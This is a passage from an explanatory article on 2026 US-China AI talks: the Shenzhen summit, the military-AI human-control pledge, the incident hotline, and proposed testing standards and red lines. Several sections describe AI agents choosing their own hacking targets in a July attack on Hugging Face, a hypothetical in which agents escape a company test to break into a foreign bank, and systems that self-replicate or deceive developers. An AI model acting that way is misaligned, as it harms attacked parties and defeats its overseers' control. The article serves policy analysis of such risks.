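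Neither government appears to have announced a separate session in November. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. The two governments may regard the Shenzhen conversations as the promised exchange, since Bessent had planned to raise the subject there.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

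Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

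In China's official account, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Guangming Online, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The account doesn't mention military decisions or minimum guardrails. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but so far the main evidence for the military promise is an American official's description of a private conversation.

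Even a signed version would need more precise wording. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decisions and then of "major" actions. A drone that picks its own targets might break the broad version but comply with the narrow one. Neither country could easily check whether a person had decided on a strike or merely pressed a button on the software's recommendation. The promise also covers only military uses of AI, so a developer could train a superintelligence without breaking it.

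### What each government will accept

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, as Stan reports.

This still leaves room for an agreement, because the two governments could each promise to require the same safety tests at home without giving any international body power over either country. Trump's opposition to robust regulation is a bigger obstacle, because an agreement would need such regulation to change how American companies work.

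Two days after the September announcement, a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments therefore disagree about where as well as what to negotiate. One possible compromise is to follow the example of the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain worked out among themselves and then opened to every other country.

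Chinese officials and state media also doubt American motives. A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supported dialogue but said the United States was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. A few days later, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, Mao said countries shouldn't divide AI along ideological lines or form closed circles (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

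An American proposal to slow down invites the same suspicion. In his essay, for example, Dario Amodei called for agreements with China but also for controls that would keep China behind. If China slowed its developers and the controls stayed in place, it might never catch up. Beijing had a new reason for suspicion in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met.

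After the meeting, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, AsiaOne reports. He saw no conflict between this and the promise on military decisions, and he is right that two rivals can both keep people in charge of their weapons. But his comments probably didn't help the dialogue, because telling China that the United States means to stay ahead makes a limit on development much harder to negotiate.

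Xi has called for human control more consistently, but he hasn't committed China to any significant sacrifice either. Neither leader has publicly offered to restrict his own country's most advanced models.

### What the agreement leaves out

The September texts contain no limit on development, no mandatory safety test for developers and no method of verification. The incident channel is the most concrete part, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. Officials also hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

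The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, did little damage, so American officials might not have considered it a threat to national security. Chinese officials might still have wanted a warning, because the agents chose their own targets and could have chosen one in China.

Open-weight models pose a different problem for Bessent's proposal that each side warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. If a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government may not know about it.

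Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem and defined which incidents had to be reported. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Negotiators could adapt this to AI by requiring a warning whenever a system acts outside its developer's control and reaches computers in the other country. This rule would cover runaway agents without requiring either government to disclose ordinary spying.

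A government also can't tell another about an incident it doesn't know about. No federal law requires American frontier developers to report incidents to Washington, and California's law normally gives them 15 days to tell the state. OpenAI publicly admitted its role in the July attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been of little use during those five days unless OpenAI had already told the US government. Congress could fix this without China's help by requiring developers to report serious incidents to a federal office within hours.

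### What a hotline can do

Commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was really a teleprinter link. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

An AI hotline could be useful in a similar way. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators see an attack from American servers and can't tell whether it came from the military, a criminal or a runaway program. Washington could use the hotline to tell Beijing it was an accident and that the company was shutting the agents down. Without that message, Beijing might assume the American military was responsible and retaliate.

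Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it an accident. The message would be more convincing if it included technical details that Chinese engineers could check, such as the addresses of the servers and a way to block the agents. This is one reason to agree in advance on what an alert should contain.

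A crisis hotline is useful only if the other side answers. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts for hours. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, even though the two defence ministries already had a telephone link.

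A government that feared losing its lead might also hold back a warning until it was sure its rival had noticed the incident. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. To explain an incident like that fully, the United States would have to tell its main rival that the model existed and how well it could hack.

A hotline can reduce the danger of misreading an accident, but it does little about the pressures that make accidents more likely. A developer that skips a month of testing to stay ahead gains the same time with or without a hotline. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if better communication lowered enmity from 1 to 0.9, a developer leading by 0.3 would raise its safety level only from 0.3 to 0.33. A shared safety floor of 0.5 would raise it to 0.8.

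The regular dialogue might do more than the hotline over time. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, two states may each be willing to pause if they trust the other to do the same. Officials who meet regularly have a better chance of finding out whether they are in that situation. Each state needs confidence about what the other will do next, but the hotline only alerts them to incidents that have already happened.

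### What the two sides could agree next

In an article published by Caixin, the law professor Gilad Abiri suggests that the talks cover how to prevent incidents as well as how to handle them, by discussing what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests before release, they would share a modest minimum standard for safety.

Both countries would have to change their laws. China would need to add tests for abilities such as hacking to its existing assessment of public chatbots, and Congress would have to pass a first federal testing requirement. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be a sensible start. Some methods would be too sensitive to share, because a good test of whether a model can build a weapon contains useful information about building one.

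American officials would find compliance easier to check than Chinese officials would. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American government evaluators can download and test them, as they did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The leading American models run on their makers' servers, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer them in China. Beijing would probably want some access for its own testers, or a third party it trusted, before relying on American promises.

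Scientists from both countries have gone further. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others concern weapons, serious cyberattacks and systems that deceive their own developers. The proposal doesn't bind either government, but it shows that experts on both sides can agree on how to describe the dangers.

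The line on self-improvement would address the race more directly than tests before release, because it would also cover models that companies use only internally. But it would need much more verification, because inspectors would have to see what a company's models were doing inside its research labs. Neither government has said it would let the other's inspectors in.

An agreement could start with steps that need no inspectors. The two governments could name the officials who will respond on the channel, define what counts as an incident and rehearse with an invented one. A failed exercise would be embarrassing but would reveal problems before a real emergency. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions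 and the unfinished tariff deal could strain relations, and the AI talks depend on the same negotiators.
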